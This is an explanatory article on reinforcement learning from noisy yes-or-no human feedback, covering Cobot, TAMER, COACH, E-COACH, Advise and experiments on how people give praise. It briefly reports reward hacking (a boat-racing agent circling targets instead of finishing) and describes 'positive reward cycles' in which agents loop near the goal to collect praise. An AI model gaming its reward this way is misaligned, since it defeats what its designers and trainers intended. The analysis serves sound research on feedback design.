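# Learning from noisy yes-or-no human feedback in reinforcement learning, and weighting it against environment reward

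## Two signals for one learner: environment reward and human approval

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. A formula usually supplies this *environment reward*, for example as points in a game or a bonus when a robot arm lifts a block. A person can supply a second signal, *binary feedback*, by watching the agent and marking what it does as good or bad. A family of methods trains one agent on both signals.

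Environment reward comes from a formula, which produces a number at every step and gives the same number for the same situation. Human feedback is less reliable, because people respond to only some steps, often late and sometimes wrongly, and eventually get bored. But a person may notice what the formula leaves out. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) describes an agent that drove a boat in a race. Its designers wanted it to reach the finish, but it earned more reward by hitting certain targets along the track, so it learned to do that instead. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the measured reward goes up through behaviour nobody wanted, and in this case any spectator could have objected to the behaviour.

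### A corridor with a goal at one end

In a simple example, an agent moves along a row of five squares numbered 1 to 5. It starts in square 1, and its goal is square 5. Its *state* is the square it is in, and in each state it has two *actions*, left and right. If it moves left from square 1, it stays there. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, or *episode*. Every other step gives 0. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Always moving right is one policy, and tossing a coin at every square to choose the direction is another.

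What the agent learns to maximise is the *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with the later ones shrunk:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and when γ is near 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always steps right from square 1 collects rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, so its return is 0.9³, or 0.729. From square 4, its return is 1.

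The *state value* V(s) is the return to expect from a state under the current policy. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the return to expect from taking one particular action first and following the policy after that. Take square 3 under "always right". A step right leads to square 4, which is worth 1, so Q is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A step left leads to square 2, which is worth 0.81, so Q is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The *advantage* is the gap between the two kinds of value, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, read it as a measure of whether the chosen action does better or worse than expected. For the whole corridor, under "always right":

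| Square | Q, step right | Q, step left | Advantage of right | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0 | −0.073 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.656 | 0 | −0.154 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 0.729 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.810 | 0 | −0.190 |

Stepping right is the correct move everywhere, but its advantage is zero throughout the column because the policy already steps right. For an agent that still chooses its direction by coin toss, stepping right from square 3 has an advantage of about +0.17. The advantage measures how much better a move is than the policy's current behavior, so a correct move's advantage shrinks to zero as the policy improves.

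### Why a distant reward teaches slowly

The agent starts without any of these numbers. If it first chooses left or right with equal probability, it takes 20 steps on average to reach a goal four squares away. The average grows roughly with the square of the distance, so in a corridor of 50 squares it is 2,450 steps. Until the agent first reaches the goal, the reward is 0 at every step, so it has no evidence that right is better than left.

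Even the first success teaches little. A common algorithm, Q-learning, corrects its estimates after every step. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, give the rule:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here s′ is the next state and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the correction. If all estimates start at 0, the first arrival at the goal raises only the value of stepping right from square 4. If the agent then walks straight to the goal each time, the estimate for square 3 rises above zero on the second run, square 2 on the third, and square 1 on the fourth. Other algorithms pass value back faster, but the agent still has to reach the first reward. Learning takes much more experience in larger tasks. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*,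 note that an agent may need millions of samples to learn a good policy for a video game.

A person watching the corridor can see where the goal is, so they can mark the agent's first step to the right as good. Four correct marks, one per square, determine the whole policy before the agent has ever reached square 5. The person doesn't need to be good at the task. Zhang and colleagues point out that a trainer only has to judge behaviour accurately, and they cite an agent that became better at its task than its trainers were. It was trained with deep TAMER, a method that learns to predict a trainer's feedback.

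Arzate Cruz and Igarashi expect human feedback to help where the environment rarely gives any reward, as in the corridor. They also suggest that arguably any algorithm will find a high-reward policy sooner if it includes human knowledge. That holds only if the knowledge is right, because someone who has mistaken the left end for the goal can mislead the agent just as quickly.

The simplest way to use both signals is to add them. Najar and Chetouani describe the plain sum and also a version that multiplies the human part by a factor, here called the *feedback weight* w:

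$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + w\,H(s,a)$$

R is the environment reward, and H is the human feedback or a prediction of it. If the weight w on H is 0, the person has no influence. At the other extreme, some systems drop R and learn only from H.

### Why designers ask for yes or no

Designers often ask trainers for simpler feedback than marks out of ten because it is easier to give. In the interface of *FRESH* (2020), a method for shaping rewards with human feedback, the operator judges only whether a state or an action is good or bad, on the grounds that people find this easier than choosing a number. The operator can also choose "not sure" or "skip", which save time but do not train the agent.

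*Multi-trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning System* (2022), which describes a way to pool the labels of several trainers, gives the same reason and adds that noise in a two-valued signal is easier to correct. This may be because a majority vote settles the matter when one trainer calls a step good and two call it bad, whereas scores of 7, 4 and 2 could mean either that the trainers disagree about the step or that they use the scale differently. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly argues that scores express more, but that people calibrate them poorly, differ more from one another, and shift their scores with the order in which examples appear.

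A good-or-bad label carries at most one bit of information, the same limit that *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) gives for a choice between two options. It often carries less: if nine labels in ten are "good", the average label carries about half a bit. In the corridor, one bit is all there is to learn about a square, because "bad" for left means "good" for right. With nine actions, a "bad" label rules out one and leaves eight.

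It's still unsettled whether binary labels are better than scores. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists work by Yu and colleagues showing that scores can beat binary labels if the method takes the labellers into account. Scores do seem to carry extra information, but a designer may have to model the people who give them to use it.

### From buttons to brain signals

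Poole and Lee sort feedback by its medium. A button press or a very simple spoken phrase is *explicit* feedback because the person addresses the agent directly. A thumbs-up or an emoji reaction under a chatbot's message is also explicit, though the user may have meant it as part of the conversation and not as training. *Implicit* feedback comes from social cues such as facial expression, body language or tone of voice. *Intrinsic* feedback comes from bodily signals, especially those from the brain.

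An electroencephalograph (EEG), a set of electrodes on the scalp, can pick up a characteristic wave when someone sees a mistake. The voltage dips between 80 and 300 milliseconds after the event and peaks between 200 and 500. Software filters the recording, and a trained classifier predicts whether the wave is present. This method is attractive because the watcher doesn't have to do anything. But the clean wave that Poole and Lee plot is an average over 185 trials with one subject. An agent that learns from each event as it happens has only one trial, mixed with other brain activity.

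Human feedback may reach the learning algorithm as just +1 or −1, whether it began as a button press, a smile or a brain wave. A wrong label from a button press is usually the person's error, but one from a smile or a brain wave may equally be the decoder's, and the number is the same in either case. The allowed answers also vary. Najar and Chetouani list systems that take +1 or −1, systems that take "correct" or "wrong", and one that takes only praise, such as "Bravo!", where the only hint of a mistake is the absence of praise.

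### Cobot and its users

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi count a chat-room program named Cobot among the first systems to include people in the reinforcement learning loop. Najar and Chetouani trace the use of evaluative feedback further, at least to work by Dorigo and Colombetti in 1994. Cobot ran in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world founded in 1990, mostly in a busy public room. *Cobot* (2001), by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes what happened when they let it act unprompted.

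Every few minutes Cobot picked one of nine actions. It could stay silent, raise a topic (in one of four ways), start a "roll call" (in one of two ways), remark on the mood of the room, or introduce two users to each other. A roll call was a local word game in which people chime in to agree with a phrase. Anyone present could type a command to reward or punish Cobot. Verbs that users already directed at one another, such as *hug* and *spank*, also counted, but at a lower value. There was no environment reward. Cobot learned a separate set of preferences for each user and then mixed the policies of whoever was in the room, partly to keep a few enthusiasts from controlling its behavior.

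Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions and received 3,171 rewards or punishments from 254 users, roughly one for every twenty actions. Most of these users (218) gave 20 or fewer, but one enthusiast, "User M", gave 594, nearly a fifth of the total. The software also credited some feedback to the wrong action. Cobot still replied when people spoke to it, and if a user rewarded a reply, the reward went to Cobot's last unprompted action instead.

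For most users, the learned policy stayed close to chance. But for User M, it chose roll calls with probability 0.99, and for User S, who gave only 69 rewards and punishments, it chose remarks about the room with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 by chance. So learning from sparse approval worked for the few people who had clear preferences and kept expressing them.

The longer account, *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000), reports that users could reward the same action several times and that the software summed the results, so the signal could take more than two values. User M's 594 events add up to about 608 units of feedback, close to one each. User S's 69 events add up to about 106, or about 1.5 each, evidently because User S repeated the command, presumably for emphasis.

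Average reward usually rises when reinforcement learning succeeds, but Cobot's fell. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that tastes change, and people in LambdaMOO prized novelty, so a popular feature could become annoying. The other is that users saw no need to keep rewarding Cobot once it behaved as they liked. Users M and S both gave less feedback over the months, even though Cobot had learned their preferences.

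The second explanation is plausible, but the direct evidence for it comes from two people, and the logs would look the same if a trainer had tired of training. The designers' broader conclusion, that average reward is a poor measure here, holds either way, because average reward would fall for any agent that counts silence as zero.

### Three questions

Isbell and colleagues had to decide by hand several questions that later researchers studied in their own right, including what a label means. Say the agent steps right from square 3 and the person answers "good". The answer could mean that right is the correct move there, or it could be worth a point, to be added to other points. It could also mean "better than what you have been doing", in which case praise should taper off as the agent improves, much as it did in LambdaMOO. Zhang and colleagues compare methods based on each reading. They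 also report a finding by MacGlashan and colleagues that the convergence of such algorithms depends critically on whether the feedback matches the reading the algorithm assumes.

An agent that learns from both signals needs a rule for how much a label should count against environment reward. Cobot's designers did not face this question because they had only one of the two signals. A fixed weight is hard to defend even in the corridor example. Labels from a trainer who is right nine times in ten help a great deal before the agent has found the goal, and much less once it has walked there a hundred times. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2019 that effective ways to combine the two sources were still to be explored, though several proposals existed.

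The last question is whether results from simulated trainers hold for real people. Isbell and colleagues judged experiments in LambdaMOO "virtually impossible to replicate", and any study with live trainers is slow and expensive to repeat. Simulated trainers avoid that problem, and much of the evidence on the first two questions comes from them, including the result by MacGlashan and colleagues. But a simulated trainer doesn't get bored, change its preferences or stop giving feedback once it is satisfied, unless someone programs it to.

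## What a yes or no says about an action

Researchers have built algorithms on four interpretations of a "good" for stepping right from square 3 in the corridor. The label could be a point to add to the agent's total, a sign that right is the correct move, a sign that stepping right is better than the agent's usual behaviour, or a sample of the person's approval, which the agent should learn to predict.

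In a task with a single choice, such as which lever to press, these interpretations lead to much the same behaviour. When a task requires a sequence of actions, the behaviour differs, and an agent built on the wrong interpretation may never finish.

### Praise as a reward

The simplest approach keeps the Q-learning rule but replaces the environment reward r with the label f, so Q(s,a) moves toward f + γ max Q(s′,a′). Praise for one step also raises the value of the steps that led to it, because of the γ term. Najar and Chetouani list Cobot as an example of this approach.

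Now suppose the person says "good" after every step right and stays silent after every step left. An agent that walks straight to the goal collects four praises, and then the run ends. An agent that steps back from square 4 to square 3 and forward again collects another praise, and it can repeat this for as long as the run lasts. If future rewards count for enough, it learns to pace up and down next to the goal without entering it. This is a *positive reward cycle*, a series of steps that brings the agent back to where it started with a net gain:

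$$f_0 + \gamma f_1 + \gamma^2 f_2 + \dots + \gamma^n f_n > 0$$

In the corridor, the person can prevent this by saying "bad" after every step left, which makes the loop worth roughly nothing. That may not be enough in a larger space. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) used a three-by-three grid of tiles in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach a house in the top right, keeping to a path along the left and top edges. The other four tiles are a garden the dog should avoid.

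The dog can walk up, up and right along the path, then down and down through the garden, and finally left, back to the start. The two steps down are wrong, and the other four are right, including the last, because it takes the dog out of the garden. If every right step earns +1 and every wrong step −1, each lap is worth +2 before discounting, and a dog that collects praise has no reason to go home. The teacher can remove the loop by punishing the garden steps more heavily, or by saving most of the praise for when the dog enters the house.

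### Approval as something to predict

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, avoids the loop because the agent never adds labels up. Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, explain why. A person who watches an agent already has an idea of where its actions will lead, so the judgement "good" covers the long-term effects as well as the immediate ones. The agent therefore only has to learn which label the person would give, and then choose the action with the highest prediction:

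$$\hat{H}(s,a) \leftarrow \hat{H}(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,f - \hat{H}(s,a)\,], \qquad a = \arg\max_{a} \hat{H}(s,a)$$

Ĥ is the predicted label. This version, which uses a table of predictions for a small task, is the Q-learning rule with γ set to 0. In the corridor, praising the agent for stepping right in each square is enough to send it straight to the goal.

Knox and colleagues also found some evidence that accumulating approval does harm. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to climb out. Two of the researchers trained agents for 10 of 500 episodes. When the agent added predicted approval to its environment reward, its performance improved at first, but it collapsed within 50 episodes of the trainer leaving and took about 100 more to recover. When predicted approval affected only the choice of the current action,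 performance did not collapse. Knox and colleagues conclude that the agent should discount human approval more steeply than environment reward.

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced the table with a neural network that takes the game screen as its input. They train it to minimise a weighted squared error:

$$\ell = c\,[\,\hat{H}(s,a) - f\,]^2$$

The factor c is the probability that a label refers to this action, given when the label arrived. Warnell and colleagues assume that a label refers to an action 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier, so one "good" changes the prediction for several recent actions. They also trained the image-processing part of the network beforehand on screens from random play, so the person had much less to teach.

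With 15 minutes of human feedback, the agent learned to play the Atari game Bowling better than other deep reinforcement learning methods, which had scored between 35 and 70 points out of 270 after days of training. Bowling suits this method, though, because the reward arrives late but a spectator can quickly judge whether the ball is heading for the pins.

TAMER fails when the person doesn't look ahead. Suppose the person in the corridor says nothing until the agent enters the goal, then says "good". The agent learns to step right from square 4 but has no preference in squares 1 to 3, because the rule never passes praise back to earlier steps. Q-learning would solve the task with the same labels. A mistaken prediction can also trap a TAMER agent. Some agents in Mountain Car did well most of the time but, from certain starting positions, drove back and forth forever.

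### A label as the correct answer

Ho and colleagues describe a learner that takes "good" to mean "this is what I want you to do here". It keeps a probability for every policy the teacher might have in mind. The corridor has 16 such policies, since there are two choices in each of four squares. A "good" for stepping right from square 3 fits eight of them. If the teacher never makes mistakes, the learner can discard the other eight, and four labels, one in each square, are enough to identify the policy.

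The dog's grid allows 2,592 policies, and the learner keeps all of them as candidates. After each label, it multiplies every policy's probability by the chance that a teacher who wanted that policy would have given that label. Repeated praise can't create a loop, because a second "good" for the same step only confirms the first. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) count two other methods in this group, one of them the Advise algorithm, which Griffith and colleagues introduced.

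This learner relies on teachers to praise only correct steps. If they also praise steps that are merely harmless or an improvement, it wrongly treats those steps as correct.

### Do people reward or communicate?

Ho and colleagues used the garden to test whether people think of praise as an incentive or a message. People should avoid creating loops if they think of it as an incentive, but loops won't bother them if they think of it as a message.

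In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online watched 24 dogs take one step each, which covered every possible step on the grid. They responded to each step with a slider from a mild electric shock (−1) to treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. On average, the responses to the six steps of the loop through the garden added up to +1.20.

The researchers asked the 39 teachers whether a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all, and 35 thought it would. Based on each teacher's own answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that they thought a dog would find worthwhile.

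Ho and colleagues tested whether treats and shocks work as incentives while words work as messages. They gave 40 people only physical responses to use, such as a rub or a biscuit, and another 40 only verbal ones. Loops were about equally common in both groups, with 36 people creating them in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group. A later series of experiments, *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference*, similarly found that people expected a harmless punishment that carried a message to work as well as a harmful one.

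Teachers might change how they gave feedback once they saw a dog exploiting it, so the last set of experiments used dogs that actually learned from feedback. Each of 180 people trained one of six programs for ten "game days". Four of the programs treated praise as reward to collect, and two treated it as a message about the correct policy. All six learned to stay on the path, but people reliably taught only the two message-based programs to go into the house. The other four tended to walk back and forth along the path collecting praise.

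The teachers of these reward-collecting dogs did not reduce their praise for the intermediate steps any more than the other teachers did. The programs that were better at maximising reward were harder to teach, but a simulated teacher that mostly rewarded entering the house succeeded with all six. The main result held in two further experiments with 180 people each, one of which replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy.

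This is strong evidence that people don't design their feedback as an incentive scheme, at least for imaginary pupils on a nine-tile grid. But it doesn't show that "good" means "correct". In the first experiment, 15 people praised right steps and punished wrong ones, which roughly fits that interpretation. Another 16 praised any step onto a path tile, even when the dog was walking away from the house. Most of these 16 had mentioned the house when the researchers asked what they were supposed to teach, so they had probably understood the task. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first. Either way, a learner that read their praise as "correct" would have learned that it was correct to walk along the path away from the house.

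People also praise correct actions less over time. In another experiment, 41 people taught a single dog whose improvement the researchers had programmed in advance. The dog behaved perfectly for seven straight days, then walked the garden loop on day 12. By then the loop earned only +0.19 on average, not significantly different from zero. Praise for correct steps on the path had dropped steadily but was still clearly positive, at about +0.43. If the feedback measured only correctness, it would not have dropped, because a correct step on day 12 is as correct as one on day 2.

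### The same step, praised and punished

Trainers may praise less simply because they get tired. To find an effect that tiredness couldn't explain, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people would praise a step from one dog and punish the same step from another, depending on how each dog had behaved before.

People recruited online trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told them that the dog already had some training and was now "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels much like those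 in Ho's experiments and "do nothing" in the middle.

Each person saw three episodes. In the first two, the dog behaved as its description suggested. In the third, every dog took the detour. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the ratings for the first step of that episode, where everyone saw the same dog, tile and movement, and only the dog's earlier behavior differed.

Trainers gave the step an average of +9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after alright behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. The bad condition differed significantly from each of the others (p < 0.01), but the alright and good conditions did not differ significantly from each other. The positive average is the weakest of the three results because it only just differs from zero in a one-sided test. The median in the bad condition was +24, and the average was much lower evidently because some trainers punished the formerly bad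 dog anyway.

These ratings are a problem for any algorithm that assumes a fixed label for each action in each state. Such an algorithm would receive feedback that the detour is correct and later that it is wrong. MacGlashan and colleagues propose the advantage (Q − V) instead of a fixed label, because the advantage changes when the policy changes. Suppose the first step is worth 2 on the bad route, 6 on the detour and 9 on the short route. If the dog nearly always takes one of these routes, V is close to the value of that route.

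| The dog's habit | Value of the habit (V) | Advantage of the detour (6 − V) | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad: through the green | 2 | +4 | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright: the detour | 6 | 0 | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: the short route | 9 | −3 | −10.8 | −18 |

The advantage has opposite signs for the bad dog and the good one, as the trainers' ratings did. It is also consistent with fading praise, because a correct move's advantage shrinks to zero as the agent adopts it. The advantage is larger for a big improvement than for a small one, which matches another technique that MacGlashan and colleagues recommend, varying the strength of feedback with the size of the change.

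The advantage fits the middle row imperfectly. A dog that takes its usual detour is doing no better or worse than usual, so the advantage is zero, but trainers punished this dog at least as hard as the good dog that had got worse. MacGlashan and colleagues predicted only that feedback would be more positive in the bad condition, and it was. Perhaps trainers compared the alright dog with how well it should have been doing by the third episode. In Ho's experiment, people still gave some praise after a week of perfect behaviour, which doesn't fit either, because each of those steps had zero advantage. People's feedback does depend on the learner's current behaviour, but the advantage only approximates that dependence.

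### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It belongs to a family of methods with two parts. The *actor* is the policy. The *critic* estimates how much better or worse each step turned out than expected, and this estimate equals the advantage on average. COACH has no computed critic, and puts the person's label in its place:

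$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy π. Changing them in the direction of the gradient, ∇ log π, makes the action more likely. So "good" makes the action more likely, "bad" makes it less likely, and silence (f = 0) changes nothing, which means a satisfied trainer can stop responding without undoing the training.

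Suppose an agent steps right from square 3 with probability p, and a single number θ sets its preference for stepping right. A "good" for that step raises θ by α(1 − p). If the agent steps right half the time, the increase is α/2. If it steps right 99 times in 100, the increase is only α/100, so praising an action the agent already takes almost every time has little effect.

The convergence result follows from a standard theorem about policy gradients. If the average label for each action equals its advantage, the average update points in the direction that most increases the expected discounted return. The policy then converges to a local optimum, which no small change can improve. Labels equal to Q also work, because subtracting V(s) doesn't change the average update.

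This is hard for the trainer, who can't see the agent's policy and has to guess it from behaviour. Ho and colleagues found that people are fairly good at this. When a dog improved over eight days, teachers' ratings of its current ability correlated with its true ability at 0.95 on average. They were worse at judging improvement from one day to the next, where the correlation was 0.44. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report of the same experiment, gave 0.85 for improvement, so that result seems to depend on the analysis.

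A yes or no makes it harder for feedback to match the advantage, because an advantage has a size as well as a sign. Binary labels can match it only on average, and only if the person's chance of saying "good" rises in proportion to the advantage. Nobody has shown that people give feedback this way, but the sign alone can be enough in practice. Arumugam and colleagues limited the labels to −1, 0 and 1 in Deep COACH, a version of COACH that uses a neural network, and used them only to guide the direction of the update. Their agents learned tasks in Minecraft from raw images in 10 to 15 minutes.

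### A robot that unlearned

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose to drive forward or backward, turn left or right, or do nothing. The trainer held a game controller with buttons for +1, +4 and −1. COACH used an *eligibility trace* to let one label affect several recent actions. The trace is a running sum of the gradients of past actions, in which older gradients gradually fade. For +4, the trace faded very slowly, so the trainer could reward a long sequence of actions at once.

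COACH learned all five behaviours the researchers tried, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned three: following a ball, hiding from it, and approaching it when far away but backing off when near. It failed at the two that the trainer had to build up from parts. In one of these, the robot had to travel back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. After the trainer taught the cylinder half, the robot had forgotten some of the ball half and drifted off course.

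The researchers showed why with a simple case. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever the ball was in view and to drive forward if it could see only the cylinder. First they showed it the ball alone and, when it stayed still, rewarded it with many quick button presses, which the software summed into a large value. Next they taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder alone. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer pressed the button once to reward this, and the robot drove forward.

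TAMER had learned to predict a large reward for staying. The single press counted as a much smaller reward, so it lowered that prediction below the one for driving forward. Praise can't have this effect under COACH, because any positive label makes the action more likely.

The comparison favours COACH, but the trainer was one of its co-authors and used techniques that suit it, including fading praise. The failure also depends on labels of different sizes. If every "good" counts as exactly +1, the prediction for an action can't rise above 1, and another "good" can't lower it. With binary labels, TAMER's difficulty is more likely to come from old praise. If the person said "good" when the dog took the detour early in training, that label stays in the data after the dog has found the short route. The dog may then keep taking the detour until the person has said "bad" often enough to outweigh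 the earlier praise.

### When the trainer does not give advantages

COACH has a corresponding weakness, since people who praise every step onto the path would make it more likely to walk backward, just as they would mislead a learner that looks for the correct answer. A designer can't know in advance which kind of feedback a trainer will give. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) therefore examines COACH under three kinds: advantages, one-step rewards (the immediate payoff of the action), and policy feedback (1 if the action matches the trainer's target policy and 0 if not).

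COACH can settle on a suboptimal policy because its update contains no discount factor γ, so it behaves as if γ were 1. In one example with five states, going right from the middle state brings a reward of 10 immediately, while going left brings 4 and then 10. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, which is more than 10 only if γ is above 0.6. With γ = 0.5, left is worth only 9, but COACH still chooses it. This error should rarely matter when γ is close to 1, as it is in many tasks.

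Shah and colleagues state in their abstract that COACH can behave suboptimally under all three kinds of feedback, but they argue this only for reward and policy feedback. For advantage feedback, they accept MacGlashan and colleagues' reasoning that COACH should converge.

Their own variant, E-COACH (episodic COACH), multiplies each label by γ^t, where t is the number of steps since the episode began. It also keeps a trace e that doesn't fade, so that each label affects every earlier action in the episode:

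$$e \leftarrow e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\gamma^t f\, e$$

Over an episode, E-COACH in effect multiplies each action's gradient by the discounted sum of all labels from that action onward. If the labels are rewards, this sum is the return, and E-COACH makes the same average update as REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. If the labels are advantages, the later ones average to zero, leaving only the action's own advantage in the average update. For example, an agent that tosses a coin in square 3 gets about +0.17 for going right and −0.17 for going left, which average to zero. The average advantage is zero for any policy in any state. In both cases E-COACH converges to a local optimum or a saddle point, a flat spot that is not an optimum.

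Shah and colleagues also tested E-COACH, Q-learning and the original TAMER on a ten-by-ten grid. E-COACH and Q-learning did well under all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did well under policy feedback, had difficulty with advantages, and failed under one-step rewards, which don't include future rewards.

The proof for policy feedback adds up the labels over an endless run, in which an agent that always follows the target policy gets a 1 at every step and no other policy can do better. But in the corridor, the labels stop when the agent enters the goal. Four correct steps get four labels of 1, and an agent that keeps stepping back and forth gets a higher total. Because E-COACH credits later labels to earlier actions, the step back gets credit for the praise that follows it, and the positive reward cycle returns. This didn't happen in the grid test, perhaps because the agents found the direct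 route first and had little reason to try anything else. But Ho's teachers gave this kind of feedback, and their reward-collecting dogs did find the loops.

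## Errors, gaps and delays in human labels

The algorithms described so far assume that people give the labels they intend, and that the agent attaches each label to the action the person had in mind. Real labels depart from this in several ways:

- Some labels are wrong. *Consistency*, C, is the probability that a label is correct when the person gives one. At C = 1 every label is right, and at C = 0.5 the labels are coin tosses.
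- Some labels are missing. *Feedback likelihood*, L, is the probability that the person responds at all to a given action.
- Labels arrive late, and the delay varies from one label to the next.
- The person may stop watching, so that L drops to 0 partway through training.
- Errors can differ between praise and criticism. A trainer who dislikes criticising may call many bad actions good and almost never make the opposite mistake. This takes two numbers: e₊, the probability that a good action gets a "bad", and e₋, the probability that a bad action gets a "good".

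In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues defined C, the probability that a label is correct, and L, the probability that the person gives one, for their algorithm Advise. Advise takes "good" to mean that the action is the right one. They assume that the person knows the right action and that noise corrupts some labels before they reach the agent, so errors are random and independent from one label to the next.

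### Counting labels

Suppose the agent in the corridor starts with even odds that stepping right from square 3 is good. The person has since called this step "good" g times and "bad" b times. If the step really is good, the probability of those labels is C^g (1−C)^b. If it is bad, the probability is (1−C)^g C^b. Bayes' rule turns the two into a probability that the step is good, and most of the terms cancel. Only the surplus D = g − b remains:

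$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{C^D}{C^D + (1-C)^D}$$

Seven "good" and four "bad" labels for an action count the same as three "good" and no "bad", because only the difference between the two counts matters. Each extra "good" label multiplies the odds that the action is right by C/(1−C), where C is the probability that a label is correct. This factor is 4 at C = 0.8 but only 1.22 at C = 0.55.

To be 95% confident, the agent needs odds of 19 to 1. If each label is right with probability C = 0.8, a lead of 2 labels for one answer gives odds of 16 to 1, which is slightly too low, and a lead of 3 gives 64 to 1. At C = 0.55, the agent needs a lead of 15. As C falls, the number of labels needed grows faster than the lead because more wrong labels cancel right ones. If the agent collects labels until either answer has the required lead, it needs about 5 labels on average at C = 0.8 and 136 at C = 0.55.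 If the person responds to only one action in ten, the agent has to take the action about ten times for each label.

| Consistency C | Surplus for 95% | Average labels needed | Average visits at L = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 2.4 | 24 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 4.8 | 48 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 9.3 | 93 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 37 | 370 |
| 0.55 | 15 | 136 | 1,360 |

These figures are for judging one action in one square. Cobot's users responded to roughly one action in twenty, so its figures would be twice those in the last column.

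When there are more than two actions, Griffith and colleagues assume that only one is right in each state, so praise for one action counts against the others. The probability of each action is then proportional to C/(1−C) raised to the power of that action's surplus. If C = 0.8 and one of nine actions has a surplus of 3 while the other eight have no labels, that action's probability is 64/(64 + 8), or 89%.

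This arithmetic depends on the agent returning to the same state. A robot arm with continuously varying joint angles practically never does, so its surplus never gets past 1. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, train a neural network to estimate y, the probability that an action is right, so that similar states can share labels. They build C into the network's training by giving the label "good" the probability

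$$C\,y + (1-C)(1-y)$$

At C = 0.8, the probability of a "yes" label never falls below 0.2, however low the network's estimate that the action is right. A contradictory label therefore adds at most −ln 0.2, or about 1.6, to the loss, whereas the usual loss has no upper limit. The network can then keep its estimates when an occasional label contradicts them.

Wei and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-jointed arm, using a program to generate the labels and giving the algorithm the true C. They averaged the results over 100 random settings of the other parameters. When every label was correct, the arm collected 16% more reward than one that learned from environment reward alone. It collected 4% more when 75% of the labels were correct and 2% less when 60% were, but neither of these differences was statistically significant.

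The surplus formula's most doubtful assumption is that errors are independent. A NeurIPS reviewer of Griffith's paper worried that people may be systematically inconsistent. For example, a trainer teaching a rat to pull a chain first rewards it for getting near the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Advise can't represent this change in standards. If the trainer labels approaching the chain "good" twenty times and then stops responding to it, the surplus stays at 20.

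### How consistent people are

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, measured how often people agree with themselves. They recruited 90 crowdworkers to judge three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half the workers rated each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. Everyone saw 200 clips, and the second hundred repeated the first in the same order. Nobody told the participants about the repetition, and three robotics researchers who tried the task beforehand didn't notice it.

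People who gave binary labels repeated their own answer 76.3% of the time on a task that Yu and colleagues chose because it was easy to understand. If every clip has a correct label and errors are independent, two labels agree with probability C² + (1−C)², where C is the probability that a label is correct. That would put C at about 0.86, which is optimistic because someone who misjudges a clip the same way twice still agrees with themselves.

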